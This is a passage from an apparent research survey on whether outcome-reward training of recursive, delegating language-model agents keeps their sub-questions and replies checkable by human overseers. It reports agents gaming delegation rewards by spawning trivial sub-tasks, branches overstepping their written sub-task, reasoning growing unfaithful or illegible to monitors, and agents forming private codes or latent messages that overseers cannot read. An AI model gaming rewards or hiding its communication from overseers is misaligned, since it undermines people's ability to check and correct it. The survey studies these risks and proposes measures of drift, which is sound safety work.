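A person might well have split the work in the same ways, by making each ingredient separately, reading a transcript in sections and following clues in order, but Gandhi and colleagues did not collect any human splits for comparison. They also told the model a good deal about how to divide the work. In the crafting game, their instructions "highly recommended" delegating intermediate ingredients and gave a rule for how many steps to allow each child. Sub-tasks in the game had to be lists of items and quantities,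 with an optional note, so the model had little freedom to invent strange ones. On Oolong-Real, the instructions suggested sections of 32,000 characters and forbade keyword matching.

The closest thing to a test of a human-designed split is a fixed procedure called chain-of-agents, in which each worker reads a section of the transcript and passes a summary to the next. It scored 0.203 on Oolong-Real, compared with 0.320 for RAO. But the model running it had been trained as a single agent, and chain-of-agents used about 5 steps per question, compared with 60 for the recursive agent. The gap in scores therefore reflects differences in training and number of steps as well as the quality of the split.

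On two of the benchmarks, the reward also depended on how a child reached its answer. The Oolong-Real judge had instructions to fail any child that answered by keyword matching, even correctly, and to accept only children that printed the text and read it or gave it to others to read. The DeepDive judge had instructions to fail a child, even one with the right answer, if it had merely passed nearly the same goal to its own children.

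Gandhi and colleagues avoided rewarding lucky keyword searches by writing their own idea of good work into the judge's instructions. These instructions partly restore premise 1, that each call does what a well-meaning person would do or approve of. The careful reading that their recursive agent learned is therefore weak evidence about what rewarding only correct answers would produce.

### When the reward for delegating goes wrong

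Gandhi and colleagues also trained a version of the crafting agent in which every call received the root's score. They crossed this change with the weighting by depth and tested the four versions after 100 updates:

| | Own score for each call | Root's score for every call |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per depth | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| No weighting | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Node reward did better than root reward in both rows, and the weighting made an even larger difference. The root-reward version might have caught up with more training. The result still matters for safety because it gives developers a practical reason to score each call on its own work wherever they can check that work.

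The comparison gives less evidence about whether root reward makes individual calls less trustworthy. An item in the crafting game either exists or it doesn't, so errors have few ways to cancel, unlike the miscounts in the shop. But node reward can miss one problem in the game. All the agents draw on one stock of ingredients, so a child can earn full marks for its own item while wasting something its sibling needs. Root reward would lower the score of both calls if the waste made the whole task fail. Dietterich's robot has the same problem when it takes the nearest door.

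Another experiment produced a clear case of reward gaming. The ordinary delegation bonus depends on the *rate* of success among a parent's children, so at λ = 0.4 it can never exceed 0.4. Gandhi and colleagues tried paying for the *number* of successful children instead:

$$r_v=s_v+\lambda\sum_{c\in C(v)}s_c$$

With λ still at 0.4, ten trivial children that all succeed are worth 4 points, while finishing the actual task is worth 1. The agent learned to launch many easy, unnecessary sub-tasks. The number of calls and the time per update grew uncontrollably, and the success rate fell sharply after about 40 updates. When the bonus was based on the success rate instead, training remained stable over the same 50 updates.

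This gaming was easy to notice because it slowed training and spoiled the results. The rate-based bonus still favours sub-tasks that are easy for the children, as the arithmetic for the two splits showed. Gandhi and colleagues tracked the success rate, the number of calls and the time per update, but these measures would not reveal a gradual move towards easier sub-tasks if the root kept succeeding.

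### A policy that writes its own marking scheme

RAO needs a checking program or an outside judge for every sub-task. Lyu and colleagues wanted to reduce that expense, and to get a finer score than pass or fail. In their method, Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents (SERA), the policy marks each child's work against the weighted criteria that the parent wrote beforehand, which serve as a marking scheme. If criterion *j* has weight *w*_j and the child's mark on it is *c*_j, the score is

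$$s=g\sum_j w_j c_j$$

The gate *g* is 1 if the child completed the sub-task and 0 if it did not. For letters 31 to 60, a parent might put a weight of 0.7 on an accurate count and 0.3 on listing the letters that contain complaints. A child with marks of 0.9 and 0.5 would score 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. The root is the only node whose score always comes from the environment.

SERA also trains the policy to write schemes that rank successes above failures, using eight attempts at each sub-task. For each pair of a success and a failure, the loss is

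$$\max(0,\;\delta-s_{\text{success}}+s_{\text{failure}})$$

where δ is the margin by which the success should win. If δ is 0.2 and the scheme gives the success 0.7 and the failure 0.8, the loss is 0.3. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the loss is zero. Out of every 20 updates, 16 train the work itself, two train the schemes and two train delegation, using the reward for the share of leaves that lie beneath each delegation.

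Lyu and colleagues tested this on TextCraft-Synth and on TextWorld-Sync, a cooking game in which several agents share one kitchen and may have to compete for the only knife. A program can check sub-tasks in TextCraft-Synth, but it cannot check them separately in TextWorld-Sync, so an outside language model has to judge them there.

| Training | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| RAO | 68.93% | 51.93% |
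| Marking schemes without training | 72.26% | 51.10% |
| Trained marking schemes | 74.84% | 60.26% |
| Trained schemes and delegation reward (full SERA) | 74.31% | 65.07% |

RAO's figure is much lower here than in its own paper, partly because the test included an extreme level, where RAO solved only 3.43% of tasks. The comparison uses equal numbers of updates but not equal computation. On TextWorld-Sync, SERA trained for about 24 hours and RAO for 13.

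Most of the gain on TextWorld-Sync came from training the schemes. The delegation reward raised success on the extreme level of the cooking game from 5.43% to 22.86% but lowered it on medium tasks from 92.57% to 84.95%. Its formula also rewards delegations that only pass work along, and success rates cannot show whether the trees gained layers that do this.

Lyu and colleagues also tested the version with trained marking schemes while rewarding the schemes for spreading out their scores. Success on TextCraft-Synth fell from 74.84% to 65.77%, below both the version with untrained schemes and RAO. On hard tasks, it fell from 79.90% to 52.45%. The added reward discourages schemes that give every attempt the same score, which are useless, but the spread stays the same if the ranking is reversed so that failures score highest. A scheme can also widen the spread by drawing meaningless distinctions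 among attempts that all failed. When these scores serve as the reward for the work, the model learns from those distinctions too.

SERA somewhat resembles approval from an overseer. The criteria are in ordinary language, and the parent call, which has the context for what is needed, fixes them before it sees any work. But the judge is the policy being trained, and it scores the child's work after the child has finished. The outside check on results keeps the policy from simply giving itself high scores.

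That check also ties the judge to outcomes in a way that human approval isn't tied to them. Suppose that in one group of attempts a keyword search gets the right count and a careful reading gets it wrong. An overseer can still prefer the careful reading because she has reasons to think it the better method. SERA's ranking loss trains the scheme to score the search higher. Over many groups, careful reading may score higher because it succeeds more often, but SERA doesn't reward it for being a method a person would endorse. SERA therefore makes node scores track success more closely but doesn't restore premise 1.

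SERA also relies less on outside judges. On TextWorld-Sync, it made about 36,000 calls to the external judge during training, compared with RAO's 148,000. In the crafting game, using the trained policy's own schemes and marks led to better results than using those of Kimi, a much larger outside model, which gave 73.10%. Developers therefore have both cost and performance reasons to let the policy judge itself.

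### Work that overflows its sub-task

Other experiments use trees with only one level of delegation. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an agent works in a main thread and can open a branch by writing an instruction for a sub-task. When the branch finishes, it returns a short message, and the program removes the branch's intermediate steps from the main thread. Unlike a fresh copy, a branch has the main thread in its context, up to the point where the branch opened.

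Sun and colleagues found that rewarding the final result was not enough to teach the agent to work this way. The agent did too much bulky work in the main thread and ran out of context. It also often finished a sub-task and then continued with the rest of the job in the same branch. Someone who read only that branch's instruction would be wrong about what the branch had done.

This bears on premise 3, that an overseer can check the sub-questions and the answers. Root reward doesn't discourage a branch from going beyond its instruction, because useful work earns the same credit wherever in the call tree it happens. This behavior may not be drift, however. Sun and colleagues describe it as a failure to learn, so the habit may predate the training.

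They added several penalties. One applies to the main thread when it uses more than half of its space, and another to failed tool calls. For the overflowing branches, GPT-5-nano compares the instruction with the returned message and imposes a penalty of 0.2 if the work went outside the sub-task. The trainer adds the penalty *Q* to the final result *R*, which is 0 or 1, and keeps the sum between 0 and 1:

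$$\hat A=\frac{\mathrm{clip}(R+Q,\,0,\,1)-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

The mean and the standard deviation come from a group of attempts at the same task. In a successful attempt, a branch that oversteps counts as 0.8 instead of 1. If half the group succeeded, the branch's text still gets a positive coefficient, so training reinforces the overstepping, but less strongly. The coefficient turns negative only when more than 80% of the group succeeds. In a failed attempt, the penalty has no effect because the sum cannot go below zero.

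Even so, the penalties improved results. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require long document searches, the agent solved 42.0% before training, 56.7% after training on outcomes and 62.0% after training with the penalties. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the figures were 49.2%, 56.4% and 58.0%. On these tasks, at least, a package that included pressure to keep to the written sub-task did not reduce performance.

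Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FoldAct* that an agent's summaries determine what it sees later, so a training update that changes how it summarises also changes its later inputs. They train summaries and actions with separate losses and add another loss to limit this shift. Call trees have the same feedback, which could help children and parents develop a private shorthand.

A system from Microsoft called AsyncThink comes closer to plain root reward. In Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), *The Era of Agentic Organization*, one model plays both an organiser, which sends out sub-questions and collects the replies, and the workers that answer them. All the text from both roles gets the same coefficient, based on whether the final answer is right plus a bonus for keeping workers busy. If η is the average number of busy workers, *c* the capacity of the pool and τ a threshold, the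 bonus is proportional to

$$R_\eta=\frac{\min(\eta/c,\;\tau)}{\tau}$$

With a capacity of 4 and a threshold of 0.5, the system gets the full bonus when an average of two workers are busy, and a third adds nothing. Chi and colleagues capped the bonus because a model can keep workers busy more easily than it can find correct answers. The uncapped bonus for successful children illustrates the problem they wanted to prevent. The trained system had 28% lower latency than one that runs several complete attempts in parallel, and was more accurate on mathematics. It also worked the same way on kinds of tasks it had not trained on.

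GPT-4o wrote the system's initial examples, so the system had no human way of splitting questions to drift from. Nearly all of the examples followed one of two patterns of delegation. Chi and colleagues thought this too narrow, so they had GPT-4o follow randomly generated patterns as well, to improve performance by giving reinforcement learning more to choose from.

### Does reward find the splits a teacher would choose?

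Zhang and colleagues also used outcome reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model in the recursive program where a root model writes Python code. They trained it on MRCRv2, where the model has to count and reproduce particular passages in a long text. The training texts had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and two relevant passages. After 150 updates, the model had also improved on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens with eight such passages.

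*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short versions of six long-text tasks. The results show that a recursive program can carry a strategy from short texts to much longer ones. On very long MRCRv2 texts, the recursive version's score rose from 0.02 to 0.88. That result is weak evidence about delegation, because ordinary code can do much of the task. A version that could write code but make no sub-calls rose from 0 to 0.56. The gap between the two versions was larger on OOLONG, where the model has to classify items by meaning. There the recursive version rose from 0.32 to 0.60, while the version without sub-calls fell from 0.14 to 0.

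The same paper has the most direct measurements of how training changes delegation. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab tested two models on eight harder benchmarks before and after training. The reward applied only to the root's text, though the sub-calls used the same weights.

| Model and training | Runs with at least one sub-call | Average sub-calls | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 49.5% | 697 | 15.3 |
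| Qwen3-30B, reward on short tasks | 35.8% | 417 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 43.2% | 87 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reward on short tasks | 42.4% | 214 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reward on synthetic tasks | 45.2% | 27 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, imitation on synthetic tasks | 97.4% | 99 | 58.5 |

The same reward on the same short tasks changed the two models differently. The weaker Qwen3-30B learned to delegate less and rely on code. In the shop example, this would be like switching from reading the letters to counting words in them. The change may have been sensible for a model that delegated badly, and some of the model's gain came from finishing more often within the 40-turn limit. The stronger Qwen3.8-27B delegated about as often as before but made more than twice as many sub-calls. We therefore cannot predict from the reward alone whether training will make a model delegate more or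 less.

The last two rows of the table show the closest any experiment has come to comparing outcome reward with imitation in a recursive model. Both versions started from the same model and trained on the same synthetic tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had studied each family of tasks and proposed a program for dividing the work. For the imitation version, the researchers had a model follow these programs as hints, kept the runs that passed an automatic check and a judge, and trained Qwen3.8-27B to copy them. The reward version got no hints and had to work out for itself how to divide the work.

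The model trained on reward did not learn the teacher's approach. It made at least one sub-call in only 45.2% of runs, barely more than before training, compared with 97.4% for the model trained by imitation. The imitation-trained model also finished in fewer turns on average (6.5 versus 16.1) and had a higher average score, although each model did better on four of the eight benchmarks.

A likely explanation is that reward can only strengthen what the model already tries, and a way of splitting a task that the model almost never tries may not occur in training. Outcome training may therefore leave many of a model's delegation habits, good or bad, in place for a long time. That is somewhat reassuring if the habits came from people, but here the teacher was another model and the researchers kept only successful runs, so even the imitation version does not meet premise 1.

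For three of the eight benchmarks, all synthetic tasks, the researchers replaced the sub-calls in training with ready-made correct answers, so training took much less compute. A root trained this way never receives a wrong answer from a sub-call, so it gets no practice in noticing one. That practice matters if an overseer relies on the root to catch bad replies.

In a final experiment, the model had to solve four tasks in a row, each of which unlocked the next. The model trained by imitation solved all four in 55.2% of cases, usually in one long run. When the researchers suggested that it solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy, the figure fell to 47.2%. Training the model on examples of this split raised the figure to 77.5%. A person can easily understand and check this way of dividing the work, but the model learned it from examples, and nobody tested whether reward alone would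 have taught it to do so.

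## Measurements of whether sub-questions and answers stay readable

An overseer who wants to check one call in a tree has only the sub-question, the material that came with it and the reply. This text may be hard to follow, or it may be easy to follow without showing how the model reached its answer. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* when it reflects what produced the answer. They have measured readability and faithfulness mainly in single models that write out their reasoning. They have fewer results on messages between agents, and hardly any on recursive policies trained on outcomes.

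### Faithfulness when each sub-question gets a fresh context

The main evidence that splitting questions helps is older than today's recursive training. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave an Anthropic chat model 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They prompted it to think step by step in one text (chain of thought), to write and answer sub-questions in one text, or to write sub-questions that fresh copies of the model answered without seeing the original question.

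The researchers could not observe the model's true reasoning directly, so they tested whether its answers depended on the reasoning it wrote. They had the model put a mistake into one step, continued the reasoning from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. In a separate test, they had the user suggest a wrong answer, which lowered the model's accuracy. They never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning, so a reader could not have seen what caused the drop.

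| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that change after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing sub-questions alone made the model rely more on its text, but only fresh contexts reduced the effect of the suggestion. A copy that never sees the suggestion cannot defer to it. The copy that combined the replies did see it, which may account for some of the remaining 9.2-point effect. With fresh contexts, accuracy was about four points lower than with chain of thought, but still slightly higher than when the model answered directly after seeing examples (79.7%).

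Some sub-questions made no sense without the original question. When a copy could not answer one, the model sometimes repeated it instead of rewording it. This happened even though Radhakrishnan and colleagues had added examples to their prompt to correct such faults. Unclear sub-questions are therefore not necessarily caused by reward. Reward might even remove them, since an unanswerable sub-question usually lowers the score. But the sub-questions would only have to be clear enough for another copy of the model, which may guess missing context that a person would not.

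### Reasoning in single models trained on outcomes

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested how well people could check a model's solutions to school mathematics problems. The model, from the GPT-4 family, had learned from human-written mathematics and was then rewarded only for correct final answers. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

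The trained model solved each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer, and late in training much of its text was unintelligible even when the answer was right. The 45-second time limit probably exaggerates the effect, because a long solution is hard to check that quickly even if every line is clear. Still, outcome training shifted the model away from a human style of work, despite a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

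Kirchner and colleagues then added a smaller model as a checker and rewarded the solver for solutions that were both correct and convincing to the checker. They also trained the solver to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the checker would learn to catch them. After training, people could judge the solutions that were meant to be correct as well as they could judge the starting model's. Accuracy was well above the starting model's but below that of the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax".

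A checker with about a thousandth of the solver's computing power kept solutions readable, but one as large as the solver led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. The researchers could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. In a recursive policy, a copy of the model reads each message, so the reader is exactly as capable as the writer. If the result holds there, the need to be understood by a copy will not keep messages clear enough for people.

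Later results are mixed. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), an AI rater gave the reasoning of four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, legibility scores above 99%. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used a harder test, giving small models increasingly long portions of a stronger model's reasoning and recording how often they could finish the problem. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, the more accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39.

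GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its reasoning ranked eleventh for usefulness. Its sentences can be readable and still skip steps that a weaker reader needs. The overseer of a call tree also needs those steps, so the second test is closer to the overseer's situation. But the test compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it cannot show that outcome training caused the gaps. Kimi K2 Thinking was also among the most accurate models, and its reasoning was the most useful.

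Studies that follow one model through training are more informative about causes. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning often made vision-language models' reasoning less faithful, as judged by another language model. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) finds that chess models first trained on examples of the single best move became unfaithful during reinforcement learning, often choosing good moves unrelated to their written reasoning. Models first trained on sequences of several moves largely stayed faithful.

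The chess result is somewhat encouraging for recursive policies. If demonstrations that show intermediate work make reasoning more durable, then imitation before outcome training could teach a model to delegate and also help preserve how it delegates once outcome training begins. Nobody has tested this on a call tree.

Trainers can also reward faithfulness directly. The image study tried giving credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it. *Drop the Act* (2026) filters rewards to discourage reasoning that a model writes after settling on an answer. Such reasoning fell by 11% to 100% across four domains. A comparison run that rewarded brevity produced more of this reasoning on a coding benchmark, so short reasoning is not necessarily more faithful. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), training that made the answer depend on the written reasoning also made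 shortcuts easier to see. However, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that scoring only a model's outputs during training could still make its reasoning less revealing to a monitor.

A parent model has to write down more in a sub-question than in this kind of reasoning, because the child model receives only what the parent passes on. A model writing notes for itself can leave things out, since it still has the original problem in its context. The extra detail helps readability, but a sub-question may still rely on conventions that only the two models share.

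### How private conventions arise

Agents that train together are rewarded for understanding each other, and many codes would work equally well. For example, each child could report how many of its 30 letters complain about delivery, and the root could add up the replies. The children could also report how many letters don't complain about it, and the root would get the same total by subtracting each reply from 30 before adding.

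| | Root adds the replies | Root subtracts each reply from 30, then adds |
|---|---|---|
| Children report complaints: 7, 4, 9 | 20, correct | 70, wrong |
| Children report the other letters: 23, 26, 21 | 70, wrong | 20, correct |

Chance early in training can decide which pairing a team settles on. After that, if only the child or only the root changes its habit, the total is wrong, so reward keeps both habits in place. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the general problem that agents that learn only with each other often adopt arbitrary conventions that other agents can't use. In the standard test, *cross-play*, which the paper credits to Hu and colleagues in 2020, researchers train several teams separately and then mix their members. Two teams that had settled on opposite conventions in the shop would each score 100% alone and 0% after exchanging children.

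The problem is extreme in agents that begin without any language. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), teams of agents in separate training runs learned codes for guiding a vehicle to a goal. Each code worked very well for the team that learned it, but other teams could not read it, and relabelling the symbols did not come close to making it usable for them.

Language models start with English, so a model reporting seven complaints is much more likely to write "7" than "23". *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that this tendency can survive joint training. One model described another model's internal activity in words, and a reader model trained alongside it tried to reconstruct the activity from the description. The reader did nearly as well when an outside model had reworded the description, and a reader from a different model family did at least as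 well with the original wording. The researchers had expected the jointly trained pair to develop a private dialect. The reader did still rely somewhat on word order.

Pressure to be brief can push language models away from the readable English they start with. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), one agent described an alien patient's symptoms to another that knew the remedies. The researchers did not train the models, but every character used up time. The agents kept to English when they had room for 2,000 characters and could not talk between rounds, but when they had room for only 150 and could discuss their results, they invented compact languages that people could not understand. The messages' average perplexity, which measures how poorly a model of ordinary English predicts a text, rose from about 320 to 1,700.

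The discussion between rounds was necessary, and isolated calls in a tree have nothing like it, but training could play a similar part by reinforcing whatever shorthand works. Developers create an incentive for shorthand when they reward speed or low cost. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) replaces words with the models' internal states, which cut communication delay by up to 24 times but leaves no text for an overseer to read. Shorter messages can still be readable. In successful runs from *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), models shortened their messages over six repetitions with few new words, and the listener still picked the right item.

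### Replacing one member of a team

Researchers could adapt cross-play to test a call tree by replacing one child with an independently trained model or a person and measuring how far performance falls. A large fall may mean that the tree depends on something the replacement does not know.

In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate language-model policy for each role in a team. When the two policies swapped roles, success on a planning task fell from 96% to 6%. The drop is stronger evidence of specialisation than of private language, because each policy had learned only its own role, whereas a recursive policy uses the same weights in every role.

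*TeamTR* (2026) is more relevant because it tests a model that wasn't trained with the rest of the team. The researchers replaced the smallest model in a trained team of three with a larger, newer one, and the team's score on a set of competition mathematics problems immediately fell by 18%. Lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause, because the drop largely disappeared when the researchers first adjusted the new model to the team on 500 sample contexts.

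Conventions may form less easily when only one side is learning. *R²Orch* (2026) trained a model to direct workers whose weights stayed fixed, and that model then improved the results of six other worker models without retraining. This is encouraging for systems that update only the root, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5. It is weaker evidence about RAO, where the writer and the reader of every sub-question change together.

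The range of training tasks also matters. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues kept one partner but varied the environment, and the agents learned general norms that worked with people. Gandhi and colleagues trained their recursive agents separately on each benchmark, which makes narrow conventions more likely. *Compositional RL* (2026) reports that some policies trained in one collaboration scheme did worse than the untrained model in another.

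The test needs a control, because models can do worse with unfamiliar partners even before any joint training. In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), isolated copies of the same model coordinated better with each other than with different models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models struggled with independently developed partners even in very simple settings. The setup matters, though. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reported record results with unfamiliar partners from agents that wrote their strategies as code. A drop in performance when a model is replaced after training is therefore evidence of drift only if it is larger than the drop from replacement before training.

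The newcomer also has to be one the system did not train with. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) points out that an earlier system was tested with changing workers, but they all came from the set it had trained with. Another model also can't fully stand in for a person, because it may be able to use messages that a person cannot read. In the alien-patient experiments, weaker models that never invented a language could still learn one by watching others use it.

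### Three measures of drift

Replacement is one of three measurements that together would give a fair picture of how training has changed a call tree.

**Split probability.** Take the sub-questions *q* that the trained policy π_θ writes in context *x*, and compare their probability with the one that an imitation-trained model π_im gives them:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(q\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{im}}(q\mid x)}\right]$$

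*D* is zero if training has not changed how the policy splits questions. In the earlier example, the imitation model used the uncheckable split B for 5% of letter piles. If outcome training raises that share to 28%, *D* is about 0.28, and if it raises the share to 74%, *D* is about 1.66. Harmless rewording also raises *D*. *D* does not detect a change in what the children do with a familiar question.

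**Replacement loss.** Let *S* be the success rate of the whole tree. The loss is

$$L=S(\text{root},\text{usual child})-S(\text{root},\text{newcomer})$$

and drift is the increase in *L* over training. Take the cancelling miscounts again, where the call for the last batch usually misses a complaint. Before training, the total was right 50% of the time, and replacing the middle child with a newcomer who always counts correctly would have lowered that to 25%, a loss of 25 points. If training makes the middle child always report 5 instead of 4 and leaves the last child's habit alone, the tree succeeds 75% of the time and the same newcomer costs it 50 points. Every sub-question is in plain English, and the newcomer is the more accurate counter.

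One measure is the **share of sub-questions that a person can both answer and check**. The person receives exactly what the child received and answers the sub-question. She then sees a reply, which may contain a planted error, and judges whether it is right. A sub-question counts only if she gets both correct. "How many of letters 31–60 complain about delivery?" should pass, but "Do the next lot as before" fails even if the child handles it well. Without planted errors, someone who accepts every reply would look like a good checker.

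The measures respond to different changes:

| What training has changed in the shop | Improbable under imitation | Larger replacement loss | Person can answer and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The root asks its usual questions in odd but clear words | Yes | No | Yes |
| The root groups letters by a pattern nobody can explain, then asks plain questions about each group | Yes | No | Yes |
| The middle child miscounts to cancel another child's error | No | Yes | Yes |
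| The root writes "next lot, as usual", and only its own copies know what to count | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the three measures can distinguish odd wording from an inexplicable grouping, so someone still has to read the improbable splits and decide whether they make sense.

No one seems to have published any of these measures for a recursive policy trained on outcomes. The wider literature also contains little work on messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 works. Only two of them assign a training signal to individual messages, and only one of those two estimates how the result would have differed with another message.

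Split probability would be the easiest measurement to obtain. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* compared two versions of one recursive model, one trained by imitation and the other by reward on the same tasks. Scoring how probable the reward-trained version's sub-questions are under the imitation-trained version would give *D*, although the imitated splits came from an AI teacher. We cannot tell from the published counts of sub-calls whether the sub-questions became stranger.

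The nearest result on replacement comes from Farquhar and colleagues' loan task, a fixed chain of two calls in which an untrained copy got worse at using the trained model's summaries. Lyu and colleagues got similar results with the policy's own judge and an outside one, which suggests that another model can follow the work, but they replaced only the judge, not the children. Gandhi and colleagues propose mixing models of different strengths within one tree as future work. Doing this with a trained root could also measure the replacement loss.

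People have checked the nodes of a tree only where a program chose how to split the task, as in Wu and colleagues' book summaries. The contractors in the school mathematics study judged whole solutions from a single model. Repeating that exercise on a hundred sub-questions from a recursive agent would take one person about a week, because a transcript section of the length that RAO's instructions recommended takes roughly 25 minutes to read.

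## What deployed systems show

Commercial products already run call trees with as many as 300 sub-agents, and one company, Moonshot, has described how it trained a model to manage them. Its Kimi models have a mode called Agent Swarm, in which one run of the model, the orchestrator, writes sub-tasks and gives them to sub-agents that work in parallel. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can also divide programming work among several agents.

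| Product | Public information on training for delegation | Public information on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Reinforcement learning of the orchestrator, with frozen sub-agents | Up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps per task |
| Kimi's later swarms | Moonshot describes the same method | Up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps per task |
| Codex | None as of May 2026 | Software agents work in parallel under one "command center" |
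| Claude Code | None as of May 2026 | A lead agent gives sub-tasks to built-in or user-defined sub-agents |

Moonshot AI documents the Kimi swarms in its launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, and a later help page, *Agent Swarm*. Chenchen Zhang's survey of public material up to 4 May 2026 discusses all three product families. Kimi was the only one whose maker had confirmed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning.

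### How Moonshot trained the orchestrator

During training, K2.5's sub-agents were fixed, earlier versions of the model. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), training updated only the orchestrator and treated the sub-agents' replies as observations, much like search results. Moonshot did this partly to avoid the usual problem with root reward, which is that the final result doesn't show which sub-agents did well.

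The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, *r*_perf, scores the final result. Moonshot added *r*_parallel, a reward for launching sub-agents, because an orchestrator can easily settle into doing everything itself, which the company calls "serial collapse". But the orchestrator can game this reward by launching useless sub-agents. The term *r*_finish, based on the share of sub-tasks that the sub-agents complete, is meant to prevent this. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result counted. Zhang notes that the exact schedule is not public.

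Moonshot also limited each run by its *critical steps*, the length of the longest chain of work:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_t\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

Here *t* numbers the stages of the run, *S*_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage (usually one), and *S*_sub,*i* is the number taken by sub-agent *i*. Suppose the root in the shop example takes one step to launch three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 11 steps to count their letters. This stage has 1 + 12 = 13 critical steps, while one agent doing all the counting would need 33. Launching more sub-agents reduces the number of critical steps only if it shortens the longest branch.

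A pointless sub-task can still get past these safeguards. It earns the reward for launching a sub-agent, is easy to complete, and adds no critical steps if it ends before the slowest branch. The delegation bonus in RAO similarly favoured easy sub-tasks. Reducing λ₁ and λ₂ to zero removes the incentive, but pointless sub-tasks then carry almost no penalty, so the orchestrator could keep launching them.

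Critical steps also measure how long the user waits, not how much an overseer would have to read. If 100 sub-agents each take 15 steps in parallel, they add only 15 critical steps but leave a record of 1,500 steps.

Gandhi and colleagues recommended particular ways to divide the work in their instructions to their recursive agents. Moonshot instead built training tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit, such as very wide searches, and did not tell the model to work in parallel. K2.5's ways of splitting tasks therefore probably come more from reward and less from human advice than those of Gandhi and colleagues' agents. Its starting habits didn't come purely from humans either, because Moonshot had first trained it on examples written largely by earlier Kimi models and in-house specialist models, with some human annotation.

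Moonshot's training also makes drift easier because its penalty is measured from the version of the model that produced the latest attempts. In the earlier example of two ways to split the letters, the penalty was measured from the starting policy, and with β at 0.1 the uncheckable split B rose from 5% to 28% and stayed there. If that penalty were measured from the latest version instead, B would reach 28% after one round, 74% after two and more than 95% after three. Moonshot's penalty has a different formula, so these figures are only illustrative, but it too limits the size of each update and not how far the model can move in total.

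### What freezing the sub-agents preserves

Freezing the sub-agents keeps premise 2 true for them during this stage of training, because their text gets no credit for later effects. Two sub-agents can't learn to cancel each other's errors, and the two sides of an exchange can't develop a private code together. The orchestrator has to write instructions that a model without its training can follow. For efficiency, Moonshot began with small sub-agents and later switched to larger ones. This change should also make the orchestrator less dependent on one model's quirks.

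Freezing the sub-agents does less to support premise 1, that each call acts as a well-meaning person would. It preserves their existing behavior, good or bad, which depends entirely on their earlier training.

Training can still change how the orchestrator splits a task, words the sub-tasks, chooses which replies to rely on and combines them. The orchestrator can still learn to compensate for its sub-agents' habitual errors, and would then make mistakes if the company later replaced those sub-agents with more accurate ones. It might also find wording that makes its frozen sub-agents give answers that score well for bad reasons, as one of Farquhar and colleagues' models learned to exploit a frozen copy.

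The finished product may not use the frozen sub-agents. In *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot describes the sub-agents in its tests as "K2.5-based". If they run the released weights, they share their parameters with the orchestrator, so training the orchestrator has affected them too. Their behaviour could have changed as a side effect, even without any reward for the text they wrote.

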